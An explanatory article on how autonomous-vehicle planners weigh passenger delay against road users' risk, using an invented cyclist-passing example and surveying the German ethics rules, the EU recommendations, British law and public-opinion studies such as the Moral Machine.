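# Social values in autonomous-vehicle algorithms and user interfaces

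## Where an autonomous vehicle's decisions involve values

An autonomous vehicle (AV) is a vehicle whose software performs the whole driving task, at least in some conditions. The most familiar AVs are robotaxis, driverless cars that passengers hail through a phone app. Many ordinary cars have only driver assistance, which can steer, brake or keep a distance while a human supervises and remains the driver.

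Drivers want to arrive soon, ride smoothly, obey the law and hurt nobody, and these aims conflict many times on a single trip. Human drivers settle the conflicts by habit, each a little differently, whereas engineers settle them in advance for every autonomous vehicle that runs the same software. These decisions involve social values because they determine how much a stranger's safety counts against a passenger's time, who has to give way, and when a vehicle may bend a traffic rule. Social values also enter through the user interface, the screens, apps and controls that let people see what the vehicle will do and sometimes adjust it.

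### From sensors to steering

*Ethical and Social Aspects of Self-Driving Cars* (Holstein, Dodig-Crnkovic and Pelliccione, 2018) describes driving software as a repeating loop of sensing, thinking and acting. Sensors collect information, a program calculates possible actions and selects the one with the best expected outcome, and the car carries it out.

Engineers commonly split this loop into four steps. Perception turns sensor readings into a list of objects and their types, positions and speeds. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, uses cameras, radar, lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) and high-definition maps, as the journalist Andrew Hawkins explained in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026). Prediction estimates where each object may be over the next few seconds and how likely each possibility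 is. In the planning step, software called the planner compares possible paths and speeds for the vehicle and chooses among them. Control converts that choice into steering, braking and acceleration. The loop then starts again, since the scene has changed slightly.

Values matter even before the planning step. Holstein and colleagues point out that the software works on an approximate picture of the world and that its sensors can give conflicting readings. In heavy weather, for example, the camera may detect an obstacle where the radar shows a clear street. A car that brakes for every doubtful reading will jolt its passengers and surprise the driver behind, but one that ignores them will eventually hit something real. When Holstein and colleagues wrote, lidar cost far more than cameras or ultrasonic sensors but coped better with rain, so a manufacturer that chose the cheaper sensors saved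 money and left other people with some of the extra risk. With driver assistance, a human can take over when a cheap sensor fails, but an AV has no such fallback.

Mistakes in perception also affect prediction and planning. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the official US investigation of the 2018 crash in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The perception system detected her about six seconds before the collision but kept changing its classification among "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown", and neither prediction nor planning produced a reasonable way to avoid her. Chen and colleagues use an invented night-time example to make the general point that a designer's intention to protect pedestrians has little effect if the system cannot reliably recognise them.

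Engineers have a standard mathematical model for choosing under this kind of uncertainty, the partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP). *The folly of trolleys* (Roff, 2018) explains it for non-specialists. The simpler Markov decision process suits a board game, where the software has access to the full state of the board and a finite set of actions, each leading to a new state and a reward or penalty. The software looks for the actions with the best total, counting later rewards somewhat less than immediate ones. In traffic, the software never has access to the full state, because sensors have a limited range, a parked van hides the pavement behind it, and the scene changes while the computer is still processing the last reading. The software therefore uses a "belief", a probability for each possible state of the world, and updates it with every observation. A policy is a rule that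 assigns an action to each belief.

Roff expected AVs to increasingly use such models. She added that the exact calculation can become too large for a computer, so engineers approximate it, with no guarantee that the chosen action is the best one. Companies also use different methods. Tesla uses an "end-to-end neural network" trained on video of human driving, according to The Straits Times' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). In such a system, developers choose values largely by choosing training examples, and nobody has to write down the trade-offs.

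### How a planner chooses: the cyclist case

Where engineers do write values down, the planner works with trajectories, which are candidate paths for the next few seconds with a speed at each point. The planner first rejects any trajectory that breaks a constraint, such as staying on the road. It then scores the rest with a formula called a cost function and picks the one with the lowest score. The formula usually has several terms, such as danger, delay and harsh braking, and each term has a weight that sets how much it counts against the others.

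An autonomous vehicle also needs a numerical measure of danger. Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm expected from it, on a scale where the greatest harm is 1. A manoeuvre with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision and an expected harm of 0.5 carries a risk of 5 per million.

In a hypothetical case, an AV with one passenger comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road with a solid centre line. It can stay behind until the road opens up, squeeze past within its own lane, or cross the line to give the cyclist plenty of room. All figures in the table are invented for illustration.

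| Illustrative figures, invented case | Wait behind | Pass close (0.8 m) | Pass wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to passenger, per million manoeuvres | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Risk to cyclist, per million manoeuvres | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| Risk to oncoming driver, per million manoeuvres | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Delay to passenger | 20 s | 0 s | 2 s |
| Largest harm in a crash | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Traffic rule broken | None | 1.5 m clearance rule | Solid line |

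Compared with waiting, passing close saves the passenger 20 seconds without adding to the passenger's risk, but it raises the cyclist's risk twelvefold. Passing wide spares the cyclist most of that increase, but it triples the passenger's risk and endangers an otherwise uninvolved oncoming driver, who gains nothing from it. It could also lead to the worst crash, even though its total risk (8) is lower than that of passing close (13). Someone who wants to minimize total risk would therefore prefer passing wide to passing close, while someone who wants to avoid the worst crash would prefer the reverse. Waiting is safest for all three people, but it delays the passenger.

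Suppose now that the cost function is very simple:

score = total risk + *w* × delay in seconds

where *w* is the weight on delay. With *w* at 0.1, waiting scores 4, passing wide 8.2 and passing close 13, so the car waits. Raise *w* to 1 and the scores become 22, 10 and 13: the car passes wide. At 3 they are 62, 14 and 13, and the car squeezes past the cyclist. The sensors, the predictions and the formula are the same each time. One number has changed, and it works as a price on a second of the passenger's time.

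If the designers make the 1.5 m clearance rule a constraint, the AV cannot pass the cyclist closely, whatever the weights in its cost function. If they make the solid line a constraint as well, the AV can only wait, and their choice of constraints has decided the case before the cost function is applied. Waiting may be right for 20 seconds, but it seems less obviously right on a long winding road, with the cyclist riding at 15 km/h and a queue of impatient drivers building up behind the AV.

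Roff cites 2015 work by Cunningham and colleagues, who used partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs) to estimate when to pass a slower vehicle and how to merge into traffic. The driving preferences she mentions, reaching goals quickly and rider comfort, both belong to the person inside the car.

### Ordinary driving and the unavoidable crash

Overtaking is one of many everyday manoeuvres that divide risk, time and comfort between people. A longer following distance gives an AV more room to brake gently, which protects its passengers and the people in the car ahead. It also slows the trip whenever another driver cuts into the gap.

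The speed at which a car passes a row of parked cars is a clearer example because the arithmetic is simple. Braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 5 metres from 30 km/h, not counting reaction time. If a child steps out from between two parked cars, those 9 metres may determine whether the car hits the child. The lower speed adds about five seconds to the passenger's trip for every 100 metres. Moving further from the parked cars also helps the child but leaves less room for oncoming traffic.

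Yielding also involves a tradeoff between road users. An AV that stops for every pedestrian who might want to cross delays its passengers and the drivers behind, while one that edges forward delays the pedestrian and makes crossing somewhat less safe. Chen and colleagues report the philosopher Patrick Lin's argument that decisions about braking, following distance and passing cyclists are moral choices about how much risk different road users should carry.

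A company can shift this balance for a whole fleet at once. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* (2026) relays an earlier report that Waymo had made its driving algorithms more aggressive so that its cars would drive more confidently, but it does not say how large the change was. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to regulator data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. If each of those rides had included one pass of a cyclist, with the invented risks from the table, the difference between passing close and passing wide would come to about 15 units of the gravest harm to cyclists in one month. This figure does not describe a real fleet, but it shows why a small difference in a routine manoeuvre deserves attention.

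Public debate has mostly focused on a much rarer event, a crash that the car can no longer avoid. The usual starting point is the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one other person. Surveys have put driverless versions of it to millions of people. Roff objects that the trolley problem assumes a single decision with known consequences, whereas an AV makes a long series of decisions based on probabilities. She also argues that training an AV on such dilemmas would not help, because somebody would first have to specify the right answer.

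Lin, whom Roff quotes, defends the thought experiment as a way to isolate single assumptions, such as whether numbers matter or whether killing is worse than letting die. He also notes that programmers, unlike a driver in an emergency, have time to think. Both points seem fair, but a dilemma that tests a principle will not tell engineers what following distance to set. A planner that scores trajectories treats an unavoidable crash as it treats ordinary driving. It still compares trajectories by the harm they may do and to whom, but the probabilities of harm are very high and no good options remain. How often it faces such a situation depends largely on the speeds and distances that engineers chose for ordinary driving.

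### Users, and the people who did not choose the vehicle

"The user" can mean people in different positions. A supervising driver sits behind the wheel of a car with driver assistance and can overrule it. If the car drifts too near the cyclist, the driver can steer away, and is responsible if nobody does. Tesla sells such a system in the United States as Full Self-Driving (Supervised). A version received partial approval in China in December 2026. Drivers there must keep their hands on the wheel, stay attentive and bear full responsibility, according to Teslarati's *Tesla expands Austin Robotaxi geofence to include major suburbs* (2026). Tesla has said that customers' own cars may drive without supervision in the US from the second quarter of 2027, but only in designated areas, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026).

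The owner of an AV can be responsible for the car without controlling how it drives. In November 2026 Tesla began offering its two-seat Cybercab to selected private buyers, with first deliveries estimated for December. The car has no steering wheel or pedals and runs only in Tesla's service areas. *Tesla Cybercab now on sale for personal use in the US* (2026) reports that owners must arrange registration, insurance, parking and charging. Tesla may change the subscription terms. US regulators are investigating whether a car without manual controls meets federal safety standards, according to Mint's *Tesla opens sales of autonomous Cybercab for 'select' customers* (2026).

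A robotaxi passenger has the least involvement: a few minutes in a vehicle that somebody else owns and maintains. Such passengers are now numerous.

- Waymo runs driverless rides in 15 US metropolitan areas, by the count of Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Earlier in 2026 it reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* (2026).
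- Tesla's robotaxis carry passengers without a safety monitor in eight cities in Texas and Florida, and with one in the San Francisco Bay Area. An outside tracker puts the fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles, as Kothari (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, reports. Amazon's Zoox and Motional are smaller rivals.
- Apollo Go, the largest robotaxi service in China, had reached 30 cities by October 2026, according to its parent company Baidu (2026). That figure does not separate driverless service from testing. Baidu reports fully driverless rides in Shenzhen and Dubai and tests in London and Hong Kong.

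Even the passenger's consent can be indirect. Waymo carries teenagers as young as 13 in eight US cities if their accounts are linked to a parent's, so the adult who accepted the service may not be in the car.

People outside an autonomous vehicle have not agreed to share the road with it. A road user is anyone in traffic, and a vulnerable road user is one not protected by a vehicle body, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. Waymo has more than 1,000 robotaxis in Los Angeles alone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). A cyclist there shares the road with them even if she has never opened the company's app.

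Road workers in California were in the same position in 2026. Freeway service shortens long trips for passengers, but Hawkins told KJZZ that the margin for error shrinks at freeway speed, and that advice from Waymo's remote staff may arrive too late at 70 mph. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymo vehicles from all California freeways after several had driven into construction zones where people were working. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) quotes the department's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the recent construction-zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions, and it also suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

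Potter reports that Waymo also claims 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human-driven vehicles. Even if that figure is right, the department's complaint could still be valid, because an average over all miles can improve while a small group, here the people working behind the cones, faces a danger that most human drivers would not have posed.

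## Choosing the values: law, ethics codes and public opinion

Somebody has to decide how to weigh 20 seconds of a passenger's time against a cyclist's safety. Designers can draw on the law, codes from expert bodies and research on public opinion. The law is binding but has few rules about small trade-offs. The codes are more detailed, but most are only advice. Opinion research provides numbers, though mainly about rare crashes.

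### The German rules

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed 14 people to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. A former constitutional judge chaired the group, whose members included lawyers, philosophers, a bishop, a consumer advocate and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) agreed on 20 rules.

Rules 1 to 6 concern whether autonomous vehicles should be allowed on the road. Under these rules, the vehicles' main purpose must be safety for everyone, and the state should license them only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. They should drive defensively to avoid dilemmas and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. Introducing them may be a moral duty if they prevent harm, but forcing people to use them is questionable.

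Rules 7 to 9 concern crashes that the vehicle can no longer avoid. Human life comes before animals and property. A choice between one life and another depends too much on the situation to program in an ethically unquestionable way. The software must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, or offset victims against one another.

The remaining eleven rules deal with responsibility, data and control:

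- Accountability shifts from the motorist to manufacturers, operators and public bodies. Manufacturers or operators must keep improving vehicles after delivery, and the public should learn how companies program them (rules 10 to 12).
- Central control of all traffic is questionable if it permits total surveillance, vehicles must withstand hacking well enough to keep public confidence, and users decide what happens to their data (13 to 15).
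- It must always be clear whether the human or the system is driving, and abrupt handovers should almost never be necessary (16 and 17).
- Self-learning software must bring safety gains, the vehicle must reach a safe condition by itself in an emergency, and driving lessons should cover automated systems (18 to 20).

Under Rule 9, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may still be justifiable. The Commission reasons that while engineers are writing the software, nobody knows who will later be in danger, so a policy that lowers everyone's risk is in everyone's interest, including the few whom it eventually harms. It compares this to compulsory vaccination. Once particular people are in danger, however, the Commission considers killing one to save several others wrong without exception.

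This argument works only if the programming reduces the risk to every road user equally, which is hard to achieve. In the hypothetical cyclist case, passing wide is safer overall than passing close, but not for the passenger or the oncoming driver. One could reply that most people both cycle and drive, so the policy makes them safer over a lifetime, but it would not help someone who drives and never cycles.

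The members also left some questions unresolved. Saving as many people as possible seemed reasonable to them when several are already in imminent danger, but they did not fully agree and asked for further study. They held that users have no duty to sacrifice their own lives, but also that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who have no part in creating them. This second rule clearly protects a child on the pavement, but it is less clear whether it protects a cyclist or an oncoming driver. As for delay, the Commission found no ethical rule that always puts safety before freedom, and it left that balance to democratic decision and fundamental rights.

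Traffic Technology Today reported that the German cabinet adopted an action plan to implement the results. Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has made two of the principles binding on autonomous vehicles: human life has the highest priority, and the software may not weigh lives by personal characteristics.

### The EU recommendations

An expert group set up by the European Commission went further on the distribution of risk. Its report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), made 20 recommendations to manufacturers, policymakers and researchers.

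Recommendations 1 to 6 are about safety: reduce physical harm, design against misuse, set standards for tests on public roads, review traffic rules, redress inequalities between road users, and handle dilemmas by distributing risk. Recommendations 7 to 15 cover privacy, meaningful consent, the protection of groups, openness about data collection, non-discrimination, audits of algorithms, shared datasets, understandable decisions and public education. The last five call for clear obligations, a culture of responsibility, a duty to explain what happened, fair attribution of blame, and compensation for victims.

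The first recommendation is stricter than a comparison of averages because it requires that no new model or update expose any category of road user to more risk than conventional driving does. Less congestion or pollution cannot compensate for added physical harm. The recommendation would also protect road workers if they count as a category.

Recommendation 5 would use AVs to correct existing inequalities. In a hypothetical example, cyclists account for 4 percent of the time people spend on the road but 12 percent of the deaths. Their share of deaths is three times their share of road time, and policymakers could require manufacturers to show how their vehicles reduce that ratio. This departs from the German condition of equal benefit because it deliberately gives the most benefit to the people in most danger.

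Recommendation 4 applies most directly to the cyclist case. An AV may sometimes break a traffic rule for safety, but not for comfort or efficiency, provided that it can explain the decision and the courts can judge it afterwards. In the invented case, both ways of passing the cyclist would break a rule just to save 20 seconds, so the AV should wait. The answer might change if waiting became dangerous, for example because drivers behind the AV started overtaking on blind bends.

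The group's recommendations have no legal force, and they do not prescribe exactly how a vehicle should behave in an unavoidable crash. The group would accept behaviour that follows from how the vehicle continuously distributes risk, if that distribution improves safety and equality between road users. It left the safety benchmark for others to define and warned that conclusive statistics on injuries and deaths may take decades.

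### ISO 39003 and British law

Companies can also use ISO 39003, a voluntary international standard published as *Road traffic safety (RTS)* (2023). It covers values, principles and "maxims", situations such as lane changes, negotiation with other road users and unavoidable collisions, and how to build rules, including their exceptions and violations. The standard works best as a checklist, because ISO sets no requirements for the outcome of an ethical decision and offers no guidance on methodology. ISO says decision makers may choose to certify themselves against it. The standard applies only to "level 5" vehicles, which can drive on all types of road in all conditions, so it excludes robotaxis that work only within a service area.

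Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to prepare a Statement of Safety Principles, intended to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and the roads safer overall. The secretary must have particular regard to the statement when judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely.

The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper, contains a draft with ten principles. A self-driving vehicle should:

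1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code;
2. stay under control at all times;
3. anticipate and respond to hazards;
4. adapt to road and weather conditions;
5. behave predictably;
6. improve road safety for all;
7. interact safely with all road users, especially those most at risk;
8. interact safely with the emergency services;
9. operate only within its design limits;
10. suit the territory where it will drive.

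Under the tenth principle, if a company compares its vehicle with human drivers or uses data from them, those drivers should also be representative of unimpaired, attentive, law-abiding drivers in Britain.

"Careful and competent" is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. In an earlier consultation, 56 percent of respondents supported the standard and 39 percent opposed it, several because they wanted a more ambitious one. The Department for Transport kept it, arguing that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard and that a stricter test would delay the safety benefits. It also declined to set a numerical target, because early deployments will be too small to show whether vehicles meet one.

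Principle 6 includes avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The draft does not define "disproportionate", but a twelvefold increase for the cyclist, as in the invented close pass, would be hard to defend. Passing wide may be easier to defend in Britain than under the EU recommendations, because the Highway Code lets a driver cross a solid white line, if it is safe, to overtake a cyclist travelling at 10 mph or less.

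The consultation on the draft principles closed on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The government expects the full regulatory framework by late 2027, according to a summary of the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026).

### What people say they want

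Before he chaired the EU group, the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon helped start the research on public opinion about AV ethics. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys with about 1,900 US residents. They recruited the participants through the task marketplace Mechanical Turk and paid them 25 cents each. In the central scenario, an AV can save several pedestrians only by killing its passenger.

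| Survey | Participants | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 2 | 451 | Does the number of pedestrians matter? | 23% approved of the sacrifice to save one; approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | How likely are you to buy the car, if a family member rides with you? | Median 19 out of 100 for a car that minimises casualties, 50 for one that protects its passengers |
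| 4 | 267 | How would you divide 100 points among algorithms? | The one that kills its passenger to save ten got a median of 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for one's own |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law enforce such sacrifices? | Average agreement below 50 out of 100 in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | How likely are you to buy an AV with and without such a law? | Median 21 with the law, 59 without |

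Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan call this a social dilemma. People want everybody else's car to minimise casualties but would rather ride in one that protects its passengers. Regulation is the usual remedy for such a problem, but here it might put people off buying AVs that are otherwise safer than human drivers, and the delay could cause more deaths than the rule prevented. The researchers add that the gap in the sixth survey reflects opinion at the start of a new public issue and may not last. Robotaxis could also weaken the effect, because their passengers are not choosing a car to own.

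The same researchers then conceived a much larger project, the Moral Machine, a website that Edmond Awad, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues launched at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2016. It collected about 40 million decisions from some 4 million people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors saw scenarios in sets of thirteen. In each scenario, a driverless car had to harm one of two groups, and the visitor chose which. The characters varied in number, age, sex, fitness, social status and species. The scenarios also varied in whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve.

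Three preferences stood out worldwide: people spared humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. Their strength differed between countries. Participants in a group of mostly East Asian and Islamic countries favoured the young less. Those in Latin American and French-speaking countries more strongly favoured sparing women, the young, the fit and people of high status. Participants from poorer countries were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally, and those from countries with greater economic inequality favoured high-status characters more strongly.

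People may act differently at the wheel than when they answer questions on a website. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) put 189 participants in a virtual-reality car that had to hit one of two groups of human figures. When the choice was between one adult and two or six, only 7 participants hit the larger group. Most spared younger figures, and most drove onto the pavement if that saved more people. In another test, participants could drive off a cliff to spare a group on the road. According to the best-fitting model, they did so consistently for groups of five or more.

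This willingness to die may not conflict with the reluctance to buy in the surveys, because driving off a virtual cliff doesn't harm the driver. Some participants also said afterwards that the car had seemed too slow to kill anyone. The virtual drivers may have been expressing the same moral approval as the survey participants, without having to decide whether to buy such a car.

### Objections, and the case for trolley problems

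The samples are an obvious weakness. Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge in the survey paper that Mechanical Turk workers do not represent the US population, though they note that experimental ethics has obtained robust results from these workers. The Moral Machine's participants were people who found the website and wanted to play, and millions of volunteers can be as unrepresentative as a few hundred. A properly drawn sample would solve this problem but would not address the objections to the questions themselves.

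Visitors to the Moral Machine could not brake earlier or refuse to choose between an executive and a homeless person. The German rules forbid software to use several of the characteristics that the website tested, including age and sex, and a car's sensors cannot detect social status anyway. Faulhaber and colleagues themselves noted the conflict between trolley-style programming and German law. Regulators can still use the results as a warning that a ban on choosing by age, however well founded, will go against what many people say they prefer.

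Philosophers have raised objections to the trolley format beyond Roff's point that real driving is a long series of uncertain decisions. Keeling (2019) answers four of them in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*.

According to Johannes Himmelreich, trolley cases will hardly ever happen. A car slow enough to make a meaningful choice can usually avoid the dilemma, and a car too fast to avoid it probably lacks the control to choose. Keeling grants this for the sake of argument. He points out that no real gas is an ideal gas, but the ideal gas law still describes how pressure, volume and temperature are related. In the same way, an artificial case can isolate what makes an action right or wrong.

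Keeling gives the example of a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd. An AV could save the pedestrians by ramming the motorcyclist. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, it would have to, but most people would presumably accept that it may simply brake. Keeling concludes that doing harm differs morally from allowing it. He is criticising a paper in which Julian De Freitas and colleagues call avoiding harm the "main safety goal" for any driver. Their claim is weaker than the one he refutes, because a main goal need not be the only one. His criticism would still apply to a planner whose cost function contains only expected harm.

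Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids object that reasoning about risks is categorically different from reasoning about certain outcomes. Keeling replies with the standard model of decisions under risk, in which the value of an action is

value = sum over all possible situations of (probability of the situation × value of the outcome)

Trolley cases help to determine the second factor, the value of each outcome, which designers need even when they don't know what will happen. This is a good answer to the claim that trolley cases are irrelevant. But they help less with the cyclist, where the main difficulty is how to divide small probabilities of harm among three people. Because the outcomes in trolley cases are certain, they cannot show whether 12 units of risk for one person are worse than 8 units spread over three.

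Keeling partly accepts a third objection, which concerns algorithms that some philosophers have written to take a trolley case as input and return the permitted action. These algorithms need explicit rules and precise knowledge of who would survive, while much AV software learns from data and has only estimates. Keeling agrees that this rules out using trolley cases as inputs to such algorithms. He would use trolley cases earlier, to work out which considerations matter, and then pass these on to engineers through value sensitive design, a method that translates stakeholders' values into technical requirements.

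The last dispute is about whether what people prefer shows what is right. Faulhaber and colleagues suggest that their results may serve as a guideline for programming AVs. Himmelreich also regards the choice of values as a social one, because people disagree about morality and society needs a compromise that most of them can accept. Keeling agrees that acceptance is necessary but denies that it is enough, because a majority could settle on an immoral principle. Keeling's objection seems right, and it applies to the surveys as well. If most participants preferred to save the rich, no designer would have a reason to build that preference into a car.

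### Opinion on everyday driving

The Department for Transport commissioned six workshops in three places in the UK to find out how people understand "careful and competent" driving. This topic is closer than the dilemmas above to the question of how long a passenger should wait behind a cyclist, which none of them covers. Participants moderately supported the standard, and supported it more once they learned that it was higher than the average driver's. They found the phrase somewhat ambiguous. When asked what it meant, they talked about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, choosing a suitable speed and interacting safely with others, and rarely about statistics or outcomes.

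In written responses to the department's 2025 call for evidence, people similarly associated good driving with smoothness, obedience to traffic law and particular care around vulnerable road users. One respondent warned that an AV that drives too cautiously could provoke human drivers to drive aggressively.

These answers favour patience behind the cyclist, but an engineer cannot work out from them how patient to make the car. A more useful study would give people realistic delays and risks and ask them to choose, once as the passenger and once as the cyclist. The difference between the two sets of answers would show how far the social dilemma extends to ordinary driving.

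### Settling conflicts, and who may decide

The sources conflict in places. Most people would spare the young, while the German rules forbid it. The EU group would give extra protection to cyclists, while the German justification requires equal benefits for all. A designer can deal with such conflicts in a fixed order:

1. Apply the law of the place where the vehicle will drive. A survey cannot bring back an option that the law excludes.
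2. Exclude options that violate a person's basic rights, such as choosing victims by age or status, even where the law is silent and a majority approves.
3. Compare the remaining options by the risk to each person as well as by the total, and look for a reason that the person who comes off worst could accept. Trolley cases can help here by revealing a consideration that the comparison has missed.
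4. Consult the public, including people who will meet the vehicle only from outside. Strong disagreement is a reason to look again at step 3, but it does not decide the matter.
5. Record the choice, the reasons and the name of whoever approved it, and review it when new evidence arrives.

In the cyclist case, step 1 rules out the close pass. It also rules out the wide pass unless an exception like the one in the Highway Code applies. If one applies, step 3 weighs the added risk of passing wide (a total of 8 per million, compared with 2 per million for waiting) against the 18 seconds it saves the passenger. With the simple cost function from the first section, the AV waits if the weight on delay is below one third and passes wide if it is higher. These figures are illustrative, but a real planner with this kind of cost function needs a real weight, and neither the codes nor the draft British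 principles give one.

Bonnefon and colleagues name three groups that could decide which values a car follows in a crash: consumers, manufacturers and governments. Consumers have the weakest claim where other people's safety is at stake, because those people, such as cyclists, never agreed to their choice. Manufacturers know the software best, but they have a commercial reason to favour passengers, who are their customers. That leaves governments to set the limits, because they answer to both cyclists and passengers. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving likewise made the public sector responsible for safety, and it wanted an independent body to review the guidance for programming.

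Within those limits, the manufacturer still has to choose a numerical weight for delay. It has the authority to do so only by default, because nobody else has made the decision. A regulator could change that without writing any code by requiring each company to submit the weight it uses and its reasons.

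## Turning moral principles into engineering requirements

Engineers have to decide which factors, such as delay, belong in the cost function before they can choose weights for them. Someone also has to turn a principle like "respect the cyclist" into a distance, a penalty or a prohibition that the planner can use, and the vehicle will drive differently depending on which form they choose.

### Duties as constraints, consequences as costs

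In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, Stanford engineers Gerdes and Thornton (2016) turned moral principles into engineering requirements by matching moral theories to the parts of optimal control. Optimal control is a branch of engineering mathematics used to find the steering, throttle and brake commands with the lowest total cost.

Consequentialism, the view that an action is right or wrong because of its results, corresponds to the cost function. Their simplest example is a car that follows a path:

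cost = C₁ × sum of (distance from the path)² + C₂ × sum of changes in steering angle

Both sums cover a short time ahead. If engineers raise C₂, the car steers gently and drifts a little from the path, and if they lower it, the car follows the path closely but steers more sharply. A term for injury to other people would work the same way.

Deontology judges an action by whether it respects certain duties, which correspond to constraints in engineering. A car with a constraint against hitting pedestrians brakes or swerves as hard as it must, however uncomfortable that is. Engineers could try to get the same effect by assigning an enormous cost to hitting pedestrians, but Gerdes and Thornton advise against it. When one cost is many orders of magnitude larger than the others, the calculation can become unstable and produce extreme commands. A single formula also obscures the priority of avoiding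 a collision over steering smoothly.

The third match is with virtue ethics, which is concerned with how a good person in a given role would act. Gerdes and Thornton use it as a guide to setting weights. A taxi might put more weight on comfort, as a good chauffeur would, and an ambulance might keep further away from pedestrians because of the medical duty to do no harm. This match is looser than the other two because a taxi's role suggests that comfort should count for more than in a delivery van, but not how much more.

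Constraints can also conflict, for example when a car can avoid a collision only by crossing a line it must not cross. No trajectory is then allowed, but the car still has to do something. Engineers usually handle this with a soft constraint, which holds as long as some trajectory can satisfy it and becomes a very large penalty when none can. Gerdes and Thornton would set these penalties so that the car avoids pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third.

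Almost any way of passing a cyclist carries some chance of a crash, so engineers have to write a constraint against collisions as a limit on that chance or on the risk. With the illustrative figures for the cyclist, a limit of 10 per million on the risk to any one person excludes the close pass, which exposes the cyclist to a risk of 12 per million, but allows the wide one. A limit of 2.5 per million also excludes the wide pass, which exposes the passenger and the oncoming driver to 3 per million each. Whoever sets the limit decides how much danger is acceptable, much as someone who sets a weight does.

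### The double yellow line

The choice between constraint and cost matters most for traffic laws. *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (Thornton, 2018) reports an experiment in which a real autonomous vehicle on a two-lane road encountered an obstacle blocking its lane. A double yellow line, which US drivers normally may not cross, separated the lane from oncoming traffic. The steering software balanced three aims: following the path, avoiding the obstacle and obeying the law.

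Thornton told the technology site New Atlas that the car had to stop behind the obstacle when the line was a strict constraint. If the law was treated as a cost instead, the car could cross the line and continue. It could squeeze by the obstacle, which kept the violation small but which Thornton called "very uncomfortable for the occupant in the passenger seat", or it could swing well into the other lane if that was safe.

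Gerdes and Thornton simulated a similar road with a fully blocked lane and a shoulder on the right. With hard constraints on both edges of the lane, the car stopped and also blocked the traffic behind it. With soft constraints and a low penalty for crossing the centre line, as in a passing zone, it went round on the left. Where poor visibility made that too dangerous, it could use the shoulder. The constraint against collisions applied throughout, so the car never pulled out in front of oncoming traffic.

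Traffic laws may work better as costs, which an algorithm weighs against other goals, than as strict constraints, since human drivers already treat them that way. People roll through stop signs, drive slightly over the limit and cross the line to get past a double-parked car. Autonomous vehicles that never did these things might slow traffic enough to become unpopular.

Gerdes later took a stricter view. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), an interview about his work with Ford, he says that an AV should break a traffic law only when necessary to avoid a collision. It may cross the center line to avoid hitting a bicycle if nothing is coming, but it may not speed just because everybody else does.

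His later position is easier to defend in court and closer to the EU recommendations. But taken literally, it leaves the car stuck behind the double-parked van, because stopping has already prevented the collision. A better solution is to write the exceptions into the constraint. Britain's Highway Code, for example, lets drivers cross a solid line to pass a stationary vehicle when the road is clear.

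The cyclist case shows how a penalty differs from a constraint. Suppose, for illustration, that the 1.5 m clearance rule is a constraint, each second of delay adds 1 to the score, and crossing the solid line adds 20. Passing wide then scores 8 + 2 + 20 = 30, and waiting scores 2 plus the delay in seconds. The car waits if it expects a delay of less than 28 seconds and crosses the line if it expects a longer one. If the line were a constraint, the car would wait for as long as the cyclist stayed ahead.

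### Value sensitive design at a hidden crosswalk

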